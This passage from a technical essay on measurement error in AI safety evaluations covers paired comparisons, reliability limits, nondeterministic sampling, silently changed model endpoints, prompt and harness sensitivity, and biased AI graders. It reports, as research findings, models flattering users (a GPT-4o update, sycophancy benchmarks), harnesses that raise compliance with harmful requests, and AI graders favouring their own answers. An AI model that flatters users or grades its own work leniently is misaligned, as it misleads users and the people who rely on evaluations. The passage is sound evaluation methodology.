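| Paired | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, with averaging | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Pairing and averaging work well together because they reduce different errors. Pairing cancels much of the variation in how hard the problems are. Most of what remains is randomness in the answers, which averaging reduces.

Sida Wang measured these errors for more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks. With one answer per question, the variance of the paired difference was usually close to p(1 − p). The difference between two unpaired scores would have about twice that variance, so pairing reduced the variance about as much as doubling the number of questions. All of the benchmarks tested whether answers were correct. Pairing may help less on safety tests, because developers train their models to refuse different things, and two models may therefore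 be less likely to mishandle the same requests.

Evaluators lose the benefit of pairing if they give each model different items. That can easily happen with a tool like Bloom, which writes new scenarios on every run. By Sida Wang's rule of thumb, they would need about twice as many items to make up for it. The loss is larger if they also average over many answers. In the HumanEval example, detecting a gap of 2 to 4 points instead of 8 without pairing would take roughly 4 to 16 times as many problems.

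When items are nearly free, that loss of precision may be acceptable. If two models each have a 90% pass rate on 10,000 different items, the standard error of the difference is only 0.42 points. A worse problem arises if one model's whole batch is harder, perhaps because the evaluators updated the generator between runs. Larger batches would not remove that difference. The safest approach is to generate one fresh batch for each test round and give it to every model, including any older models in the comparison.

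### What remains with unlimited items

The standard errors above leave out anything that affects many items in the same way. Educational researchers developed generalizability theory to deal with several sources of error at once. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set it out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). In *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (2003) calls that book the theory's defining treatment. An analyst estimates a separate variance for each source of error, then divides each variance by the number of questions, markers or other conditions that the test samples from that source.

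An invented writing test from Brennan's teaching module *Generalizability Theory* (1992) shows how this works. Each person writes three essays on different questions, and the same two people mark all the essays. Real differences between the writers have a variance of 0.25. Some writers do better on particular questions, which has a variance of 0.15, and some markers favour particular writers, which has a variance of 0.04. A remainder of 0.12 varies with the combination of writer, question and marker. The error variance is:

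0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/(3 × 2) = 0.09

Reliability is therefore 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09), or 0.74. Doubling the number of questions would raise it only to 0.82, because the same two markers would still favour the same writers. A traditional formula that treats all the error alike would give 0.85. Even with unlimited questions, reliability could not exceed 0.25/(0.25 + 0.02), or 0.93. With a single marker, the limit would be 0.86.

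The same formula works for AI models. Write M for the variance of the real differences between models, and I, W, G and F for the variances of four interactions. I measures how much models differ in which items they find hard, and it includes the randomness in their answers. W measures how differently they respond to the wording of the test, and G how much graders favour some models over others. F does the same for item families, which are groups of items made from the same template, scenario or source. Then:

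Error variance = I / items + W / wordings + G / graders + F / families

Reliability = M / (M + error variance)

The full formula also has terms for combinations, such as a grader that favours one model on certain items. It divides each of these terms by the product of the relevant counts (in this example, the number of graders times the number of items), so any term that involves items also shrinks as the test gets longer.

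As the number of items grows without limit, only the first of the four terms disappears:

Highest possible reliability = M / (M + W / wordings + G / graders + F / families)

Class shocks limited the reliability of teachers' scores in the same way. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) derives a limit of M / (M + G) for tests with a single AI grader and finds that on MT-Bench this limit is below 0.8, a conventional minimum for reliability.

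Suppose M is 9, as in the first table, and the test uses one wording, one grader and 20 item families. Let W be 1, G be 2 and F be 20, so that these three terms add to 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Let I be 450, which matches Sida Wang's rule of thumb for a pass rate of 90%. All variances are in squared percentage points.

| Items | Error from items | Other error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.51 |
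| 1,000 | 0.45 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 0.045 | 4 | 0.69 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4 | 0.69 |

Most of the gain in reliability comes from the first 1,000 items, and the next 9,000 add almost nothing. A second grader would raise reliability to 0.72 with 1,000 items, more than one grader could achieve with unlimited items. Fresh items can reduce the family term too, but only if they come from new families.

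Error margins calculated from the variation between 10,000 items would not include the other errors. Using those margins, the evaluator would conclude that a gap of 0.6 points between two models was significant at the 5% level. With the other errors included, the gap would have to be about 5.6 points to be significant.

She could also raise the reliability without changing the test, by drawing narrower conclusions from the scores. In Brennan's example, someone who cares only about those three essay questions can count a writer's strength on them as a real difference rather than an error. The reliability of the same scores then rises from 0.74 to 0.88, but they no longer support conclusions about other questions. An evaluator who always uses one grader, and treats its scoring tendencies as part of what the test measures, makes a similar choice.

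### Effects that cancel

The error formula contains only interactions because an effect that is equal for every model cannot change a ranking. A model's score from a particular grader is the sum of four parts:

Score = overall average + model effect + grader effect + interaction

When the evaluator subtracts one model's score from another's, the overall average and the grader effect cancel:

Gap = difference in model effects + difference in interactions

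Brennan calls the error in such comparisons relative error, and the error in a score on its own absolute error. In the writing test, the relative error variance is 0.09, and the absolute error variance is higher, at 0.12, because it also includes the effects of hard questions and strict markers. A grader that is strict with everyone therefore matters to a company that requires a pass rate of at least 95% before it releases a model, but not to an evaluator who only ranks models.

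The three invented models from earlier, Ash, Beech and Cedar, had residuals of +6, −3 and +1. A grader that is equally strict with every model leaves these unchanged. If the grader takes ten points off Ash alone, and there are enough other models that the fitted line hardly moves, Ash's residual falls to −4 and Ash drops from first place to last. Scoring thousands more items with the same grader would make the −4 more precise but would not correct it.

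Subtracting capability also removes one kind of interaction. Suppose the grader takes off one point for every ten points of a model's capability, perhaps because more capable models write longer answers and it marks long answers down. Ash loses 4 points, Beech 6 and Cedar 8, which changes the gaps between their raw scores. But the slope of the capability line falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so the residuals are still +6, −3 and +1. This works only when the grader's bias is linear in capability. If a grader scores one developer's models higher than equally capable models from other developers, most of that advantage stays in their residuals.

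## Random outputs and changing model endpoints

A model can refuse a request once and comply with the same request the next time. Some of this comes from randomness in how it produces each answer. That randomness causes the prediction variance in a pass rate, which shrinks as items are added. But companies also change the systems behind their models' names, which can move a whole round of results in one direction.

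### Sampling at a temperature above zero

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the logits to probabilities and draws a token at random. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the standard formula for the probability of token i:

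P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the token's logit and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. Suppose a model can begin its reply to a harmful request with "Sorry", which has a logit of 2, or "Sure", which has a logit of 1, and all other tokens have negligible probability. It will begin with "Sure" 27% of the time at a temperature of 1, 12% at 0.5, and 2% at 0.25. At temperature zero, the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest logit, so the reply always begins with "Sorry".

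### Rounding at temperature zero

On most servers, a model at temperature zero does not always give the same answer to the same prompt, though in theory it should. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

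A model's logits come from very long sums, which a graphics chip divides among many small processors. How it divides them can depend on the batch size, the number of requests the server handles together. With a large batch, each processor can compute a whole sum by itself. With a small batch, this would leave some processors idle, so the software may split each sum into pieces and combine the results, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding.

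The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's traffic can slightly alter the logits for a user's request. This usually doesn't change the answer, but if two tokens are almost tied, the rounding can reverse their order. The model then picks a different token, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice. An identical batch gives identical results, He points out, although many engineers had blamed the variation on processors finishing in an unpredictable order.

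Thinking Machines gave a model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All the answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". In total, the model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. When the company used software that added numbers in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this fix increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

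Hardware can also change a model's answers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, combining two types of chip, two numbers of chips and three batch sizes. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one model's answers to more than 90% of 500 mathematics problems differed between at least two set-ups. With a 32-bit format, the figure was only 2.2%.

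In BF16, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across set-ups on a test with 30 problems, but 1.04 points on the test with 500. If errors were independent, the standard deviation would fall with the square root of the number of problems, from 9.15 points to about 2.2. The rest of the drop may be because the problems on the longer test are easier, so fewer answers depend on a near tie.

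### How often safety verdicts flip

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how randomness affects refusals by sending 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request under 20 settings, which combined four temperatures between 0 and 1 with five random seeds. A seed is the number that starts the software's sequence of random draws. An AI grader labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests received different labels under different settings.

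That range makes the models look more erratic than they are, because one unusual response in 20 counts as a flip. A model with a 5% chance of departing from its usual refusal has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 tries. An evaluator who tests each request once needs to know how often a single response gets the usual verdict. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response agreed with the majority of the five seeds 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. Both figures are slightly too high, because the response being checked also counts towards the majority.

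Some of the flips came from the grader. At temperature zero, the labels for Qwen 2.5 7B changed on 81 requests. On at least nine of these, the model's five responses were identical, so the grader alone caused the difference. The three-way labels also made flips more common. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Larsen did not test larger models, which may behave differently.

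Even the instability at temperature 1 has little effect on an average over many requests. Suppose a response departs from the usual verdict 9.7% of the time, independently for each request. The variance per request is then at most 0.097 × 0.903, or about 0.088. With 876 requests, randomness would add a standard error of at most √(0.088/876), or 1 percentage point. With 10,000 requests, it would add at most 0.3 points.

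Variation between repeated runs also largely averages out. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, reran tests of small open models at temperature zero. Only 12 to 58% of the responses were identical, and 1.0 to 4.3% of the refusal verdicts flipped, but the flips went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. In nine repeated tests of versions of one model, the refusal rate for 100 harmful requests changed by at most two points.

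Chance alone would produce about that much movement. Four flips in random directions typically change the number of refusals by √4, or two, which is two points on a test of 100 requests. On a test of 10,000 requests, the same flip rate would give 400 flips and a typical net change of √400, or 20 refusals, which is 0.2 points. Small tests can still vary noticeably. Zhang and colleagues also report that the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests moved by 1 to 6 points when they repeated a test.

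### Errors that affect a whole run

Randomness averages out in these examples because an unlucky answer to one item has no effect on the next. A change to the model or its server can affect all the items in a run. If D is the variance of such shifts between runs, then:

Error variance = D + (data variance + prediction variance) / n

Suppose that a model passes 90% of items and that shifts between runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, so D is 4:

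| Items | Error from items alone (points) | Error including shifts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.0 |

D includes only the part of a change that pushes the average up or down. A new set-up can alter many answers without favouring passes or failures. Yuan and colleagues' tests at a temperature above zero suggest that changing the batch size or number of chips mostly has this kind of effect. They compared average accuracy across six set-ups on the 30-problem test. When they went from 16 answers per problem to 64, the spread between set-ups in BF16 fell for all four models, in one case from 1.7 points to 0.4. If one set-up had given a lasting advantage, collecting more answers to the same problems would not have removed it.

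Other changes are more likely to move the average. A hosting company may compress a model by storing its weights, the numbers learned in training, at lower precision. It may also send requests to different servers, change the hidden instructions added to each request, or install a newly trained version.

A shift of this kind also tends to remain after a model is compared with others. Companies update their systems at different times, so a change usually affects one model's residual and leaves the others almost unchanged.

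Unlike a teacher, a frozen model, one whose weights and software stay the same, does not get better or worse from year to year. But many evaluators test models through a hosted endpoint, an address that accepts requests under a model's name, and the company can change the model or software behind it. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable to users, and the company withdrew the update within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that the model was called GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it days earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied.

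Whether such a change counts as an error depends on the purpose of the score. It is a real change in safety for someone choosing a service to use that week, but an error for someone comparing how two developers trained particular models, and testing more items cannot remove that error.

### How often endpoints change

Ristea and Mavroudis tracked a code that OpenAI attached to responses to identify the configuration of its servers. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each of six model names. They received between 37 and 223 different codes for each name, including the four names with a date, which is supposed to identify a fixed version. The codes show that the configuration changed often, but not whether the model's behaviour changed with it.

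For more than four months in 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints run by 10 companies. They looked for changes in the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. Rounding makes these probabilities fluctuate slightly, so the researchers averaged 24 readings at a time and flagged only large, abrupt shifts. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. They could not tell whether a change came from a new model or from new hardware or software. Two of the companies they asked declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it made changes regularly.

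Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with publicly available weights. Many companies host these models, each with its own equipment and software, so they may be less stable than evaluators expect. None of the changes affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. One of those endpoints, a dated version of GPT-4o, later produced 129 different codes in Ristea and Mavroudis's study. The two studies covered different months, but together they suggest that server configurations can change far more often than a model's outputs do.

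At a rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, an evaluator who tested 40 endpoints and returned three months later could expect eight or nine changes. The number would probably be lower if the test mainly covered leading companies' own models.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, used near ties between tokens to detect model changes more cheaply. They searched for prompts that produced more than one first token at temperature zero. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break such a tie, so one of the tokens stops appearing. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight, although they sampled only inexpensive endpoints. One of the eight changes matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with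 14 billion parameters. An evaluator who tested that endpoint before and after the switch would have measured two models under one name.

Some endpoint changes are accidental, such as the three faults that lowered the quality of answers from Anthropic's Claude models in August and early September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. The faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak but went undetected for weeks. If a fault of that size lowered the safety pass rate on the affected requests by 10 points, the model's overall score would fall by 1.6 points. On a test of 10,000 items, that is more than five standard errors, so an evaluator could easily mistake a server fault for a decline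 in the model's safety.

These studies measured how often endpoints change, but none ran a safety test before and after each change, so the typical size of D for safety scores is unknown. Many of the detected changes may have hardly affected refusals, but the GPT-4o update was large enough for ordinary users to notice.

### Telling a changed endpoint from a harder test

Using only fresh items makes a changed endpoint harder to detect, because a lower score could also mean that the new items are harder. Evaluators can address this by rerunning some old items alongside the new ones. Suppose they save 1,000 items and, as in the repeated runs above, about 4% of the verdicts flip at random. The pass rate on those items will typically move by about √40, or 6, responses, which is 0.6 points. With two different batches of 1,000 items and a pass rate of 90%, the typical difference is 1.3 points. A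 two-point shift is therefore unlikely to be chance on the saved items but could easily be chance on the fresh ones. Since old items may leak into training data, they are better for detecting changes than for scoring new models.

Evaluators can also run a model themselves as a check. If its score on a new batch stays the same while a hosted model's score drops, harder items are a less likely explanation. For models with public weights, evaluators can avoid most of the problem by running every test on their own machines. They can also compare a host with the developer's own service, as *Token Arena* (2026) does using 1,024 fixed prompts. But small changes can be hard to detect from the text alone. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compared three detection methods on three models compressed to 8-bit precision, and for two of the models no method worked reliably.

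With closed models, evaluators can spread a test over several days. If each day brings an independent shift, averaging over k days divides D by k, much as averaging over several years reduced one-year effects in teachers' scores. This would reduce the effect of a server fault that lasted a day or two, but it would help little with a fault that lasted a month. It would not help at all with a permanent update, after which evaluators can only test the new version and score it separately.

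## Prompt wording and test set-up

Evaluators usually choose one set-up and use it for every test item. It may include a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), a template that puts the same words around every question, and a required answer format, such as a single letter. An AI agent also needs a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, controls what it sees and carries out its actions. If the set-up suits one model badly, it can cause a shared error by lowering that model's results throughout the test.

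### One template for every item

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests on average across all reasonable templates, but only 87% with the template in this test. Adding items narrows the margin of error without recovering the missing 3 points:

| Items | Expected score | Loss from the template | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87% | 3 points | ±6.6 points |
| 1,000 | 87% | 3 points | ±2.1 points |
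| 10,000 | 87% | 3 points | ±0.7 points |
| 100,000 | 87% | 3 points | ±0.2 points |

With 100 items, the margin of error is wide enough to include 90%. With 100,000 items, the evaluator would estimate a refusal rate between 86.8% and 87.2%, and would be confident but wrong about how the model behaves with other templates.

The residuals would not change if the template lowered every model's score by the same amount. But if it affects only this model, this model's residual will be about 3 points too low, however long the test is.

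### A different wording for every item

Evaluators can shrink this error by varying the wording. The general error formula divides W, the variance from models' different responses to wording, by the number of wordings. Suppose W is 9, so that a template typically moves one model by 3 points relative to the others. A test with 10,000 items would then have these errors from wording:

| Wordings | Items per wording | Typical error (points) |
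|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.03 |

Every row takes the same number of model responses, so the improvement requires almost no extra resources. However, it depends on the wordings being independent, and ten templates by one author may all reflect that author's habits.

When an AI writes each item from scratch, the wording varies from request to request, so the effects of phrasing largely average out. But the test may still use a single system prompt, answer format and harness. Like changes to a model's server, these affect a residual score only to the extent that they raise or lower the model's average, however many individual answers they flip.

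### Brittlebench

The broadest recent measurements come from Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*. They altered the questions in existing benchmarks without changing the correct answers, using four categories of change:

- Word-level changes add typos or extra spaces, split or merge words, or drop common words such as "the".
- Padding adds spaces, quotation marks or blank lines at the start and end of the prompt.
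- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanation.
- Paraphrasing rewords the question.

An AI judge checked 2,400 examples of the word-level changes most likely to damage a question's meaning and found only five that had lost essential information.

The researchers tested six open-weight models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six multiple-choice benchmarks. This table gives the average loss in accuracy, in percentage points, from the most damaging change in each category:

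| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Because these are the worst cases, they overstate the effect of a typical change. The typo setting was also harsh, giving each word a 50% chance of an error. Padding and paraphrasing are closer to the choices an evaluator makes when writing a template.

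Putting quotation marks around the prompts for Llama 3.1 8B caused the largest average drop in accuracy, from 43.5% to 21.9%. That is below the 25% that guessing would give on four-option questions. The software counted only answers inside a special marker, so the model probably often failed to follow the format.

Quotation marks also changed the comparison between models. With the original prompts, Qwen 3 8B and Claude Opus 4.5 had almost the same average accuracy, 78.5% and 78.6%. With quotation marks, they scored 62.0% and 76.8%. If testers had added more questions in the template with quotation marks, they would have confirmed a gap of almost 15 points that hardly existed without them.

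A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, though many of the alterations were small. For paraphrases, the rank correlation with the original order averaged 0.84 to 0.89. For comparison, swapping two neighbouring models would give 0.94. The correlation averaged only 0.63 to 0.67 for changes involving quotation marks and blank lines.

Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in a model's right and wrong answers into two parts:

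Total variance = variance between questions + average variance between wordings of the same question

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly in every wording, 20% incorrectly in every wording, and the other 20% correctly in half of the wordings. Its average accuracy is 70%, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The variance between wordings is 0.25 for the inconsistent questions and 0 for the rest, so its average over all questions is 0.05. Wording therefore accounts for 0.05/0.21, or 24%, of the total variance. In Brittlebench, this share was about half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

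The same 24% share can arise whether templates move a model's score a little or a lot. If a template affects each inconsistent question independently, its effects mostly cancel, and the score on 10,000 questions typically moves by √(0.05/10,000), or 0.2 points. If each template makes the model pass or fail all the inconsistent questions together, the score moves by 10 points.

The shares are also upper limits, because the researchers ran each version of a question only once. A model that answers a question correctly half the time at random would look sensitive to wording even if the wording made no difference. Random variation in the answers may also have caused some of the changes in ranking.

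These are mostly capability benchmarks, so the errors measured on them would enter a residual mainly through the capability index. Estimating the errors in safety scores requires separate evidence.

### Paraphrased requests and refusals

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, studied whether models treat paraphrases of a request consistently. They took 2,000 harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, generated five paraphrases of each, and gave the roughly 10,000 resulting prompts to nine models at temperature zero. Software labelled a response as a refusal if it contained phrases such as "sorry" or "can't".

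For each refused prompt, the researchers found the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted. They calculated a confusion score from differences in the words' internal representations, the model's next-word predictions and its overall uncertainty. The confusion rate is the share of refusals with a score of at least 0.75.

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but their confusion rates were 40.9% and 0.4%. By this measure, Mistral's refusals often conflicted with its treatment of similar requests, while Qwen's rarely did. The measure does not directly count how often a model accepts one paraphrase and refuses another, and the researchers chose its threshold and weights after trying several combinations.

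A user would notice if a model decided erratically in individual cases, but an evaluator measuring average refusal rates could mostly ignore it. With 10,000 separately worded requests, a refusal rate of 4.7% would still have a standard error of only about 0.2 points. Anonto and colleagues put every request inside the same template of safety instructions, so their study cannot show how much the template matters.

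A smaller test in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) comes closer to measuring a template's effect. The researchers added a sentence about the user's legal authority to 200 requests, then reworded that sentence. In the lawyer version, a Llama model refused 11 requests with one wording and 12 with the other. Another model, Apertus, refused 34 with the original wording and 57 with the paraphrase. Its refusal rate rose by 11.5 percentage points, which is nearly three standard errors even before accounting for the precision gained by using the same requests for both wordings.

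Changes that go beyond paraphrasing can have much larger effects. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) used several question templates to request recommendations of local businesses. A template that asked for a list never led to a refusal, but two that asked for advice or whom to trust led to refusals 64 to 84% of the time when the question concerned doctors or nursing homes. These templates arguably ask for different things, but an evaluator could easily choose any of them as the standard.

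### System prompts

A system prompt can make a model refuse more often without making it better at recognising dangerous requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these effects using signal detection theory, a method from psychology. From H, the share of unsafe requests a model refuses, and F, the share of safe ones it refuses, they calculated two quantities:

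d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means refusals separate unsafe from safe requests better, and a lower c means the model refuses more readily.

They tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt. Prompts that emphasised refusing gave an average c of 0.30, and prompts that emphasised answering gave 0.55. A model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the average in the study, would refuse 82% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones at the first value of c, and 74% and 4% at the second. If the test contained only unsafe requests, the model would seem 8 points safer with the prompts that emphasised refusing, though its ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones had not changed.

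The shift went in the same direction for all 13 models, so much of it would cancel in a residual score, leaving only differences in its size. The results for leading models are tentative because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each. A human rater agreed with only 72 of 105 automated labels.

System prompts that do not mention safety may matter less. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use long-term memories, compared general instructions in the style of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on 50 examples and found no systematic effect. GPT-5.2's rate of sycophantic failures was 58% with all three. However, a test with 50 examples could have missed a shift of several points, and two other models failed every time, so their rates could not have risen.

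### Answer formats and agent harnesses

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models the same 70 sycophancy questions in two formats. The percentages are answers that resisted the user's opinion:

| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% |
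| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% |

GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 15 points in one test format and trailed it by 15 in the other. Software read the multiple-choice answers and an AI graded the open-ended ones, so the reversal may come from the format, the grading or both. Either effect would be an error shared by every item in a test that used only one format.

The main part of the study compared six models' direct answers with their answers in three harnesses. One harness let the model work in steps with simple tools, and another had a second copy of the model criticise its answer. Each of these lowered average safety by 0.8 points. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into smaller tasks and combined the results, which lowered average safety by 7.3 points. The smaller tasks usually left out the multiple-choice options. When Gringras restored the options on 200 questions, four of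 five models recovered 40 to 91% of what they had lost, and the fifth, Llama 4, recovered nothing.

A small average effect can hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.4 points, but Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. Llama 4 thus gained 35.6 points relative to Opus 4.6.

*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) found smaller effects when four open-weight models acted as assistants in a simulated bank. On 156 cases, the models' average rate of correct behaviour ranged from 87.3% to 92.1% across five harnesses. One Qwen model ranked first, at 93.6%, when a copy of itself reviewed its actions, and last, at 82.1%, when it had to search for the bank's rules instead of having them in its prompt. A DeepSeek model varied by only 1.9 points. With so few cases, sampling error could explain some of the changes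 in rank, and the test for differences between models fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reported larger differences. One harness for scientific work raised one model's rate of compliance with harmful requests by 70 percentage points, to 72%, while another left all four models at or slightly below their original rates. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, the choice of harness mattered more for stronger models than for weaker ones, which often caused harm whichever harness they used. If that holds generally, the residual scores of the most capable models will depend most on the harness.

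*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed 17 models' results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, in six harnesses. The effect of a harness on scores varied from model to model, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Averaging over four harnesses would halve the error from this variation, but adding tasks in one harness would not change it.

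Huyut recommends that banks validate the model and the harness together, because customers will deal with that combination. Someone comparing how well two developers trained their models should test several harnesses instead.

### Why some studies find little effect

In some safety data, Messing attributes less than 0.5% of the variance to the wording of the AI graders' instructions. This doesn't necessarily contradict Brittlebench, which reworded something different. Messing kept the models' responses fixed, and most were clearly safe, so rewording the instructions was unlikely to change the verdicts. The wording can matter more when cases are less clear. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), the same models ranked at the top and bottom under all 12 versions of a grader's instructions, but models in the middle sometimes switched places.

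The effect also depends on the type of change. In Brittlebench, paraphrases lowered most models' scores by a point or less, while typos and quotation marks lowered them much more. An evaluator who compares several clear, well-formatted templates should expect score changes closer to those from paraphrases.

The scoring method may explain much of the rest. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) found that scores varied much more between templates when software looked for answers in a fixed form than when an AI judged their meaning. Messing observed something similar on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Four templates gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance. A fifth template left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses ran too long and the software cut them off. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised wording's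 share of the variance to 70%.

Evaluators can fix that kind of error by reading some responses before they trust the scores. Safety tests need the same check, especially if they detect refusals by keyword. Gringras found that using keywords instead of an AI judge would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five findings about refusals.

A factor that explains a small percentage of variance can also cause a sizeable error in the average score. Gringras reports that the harness explained only 0.5% of the variance in safety outcomes, but this is variance among single responses, each either safe or unsafe. With about 74% of responses safe, the total variance is 0.74 × 0.26, or 0.19. Half a percent of that is about 0.001, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 3 points in the average score. The standard error from sampling on a 10,000-item test would be about 0.4 points,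 so the harness would move the average about seven times as much as sampling error does.

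## Reliability limits set by AI graders

Software can mark a mathematics answer against an answer key, but most safety tests have no key because a good response to a risky request might be a refusal, a warning or a careful partial answer. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* that large safety evaluations therefore depend almost entirely on AI graders. Human graders would have to read 400,000 responses if 40 models each answered 10,000 items.

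An AI grader is usually a general-purpose model that receives the request, the response and some scoring rules, and returns a verdict or a score. It may not follow the rules closely. Alloula and colleagues had 13 graders judge requests, then changed the safety policy, for example to allow a kind of content that is normally forbidden. The graders could learn new facts, such as the meaning of recent slang, but they mostly kept to the safety boundary from their training. A test may therefore measure how well each model matches the grader's safety boundary, which would raise the score of any model that had learned a similar one.

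### Graders that favour particular models

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models answer the 80 MT-Bench questions and grade one another's answers from 1 to 10. These are some of the average scores:

| Grader | GPT-5.2's answers | Gemini 3 Flash's answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.67 | 8.20 | +0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.71 | 9.88 | −0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.49 | 8.68 | −0.19 |

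Gemini added more than a point to each model's score, which does not affect their ranking. But GPT-5.2 led by 0.47 points when it was the grader and trailed under either of the other graders.

Models often favour their own answers. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven models graded one another's conversations, and all of them favoured their own, by an average of 2.6 percentage points after adjusting for each grader's leniency and each model's ability. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found the same for all eight graders of medical answers. Each grader ranked eight answers per question, and on average ranked its own 1.22 places higher than the other graders did.

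An evaluator can avoid self-preference by choosing a grader that is not one of the models being tested, but that may not help much. In the data that Anand collected, self-preference explained less than 5% of the variance from graders favouring some models over others. Length, tone and format may matter too, since different graders reward different styles.

### The single-grader limit

Anand's September 2026 study is the most detailed measurement of how far such differences limit reliability. Anand combined 14 models with three prompt configurations to make 42 systems, then had nine AI graders score each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. This produced about 350,000 judgments. The questions came from three benchmarks of general answer quality (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and from a set that Anand selected for separating systems well. None of the four sets is a safety test,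 so the figures may not apply to safety scores.

With items and graders as the only conditions that vary, the error formula is:

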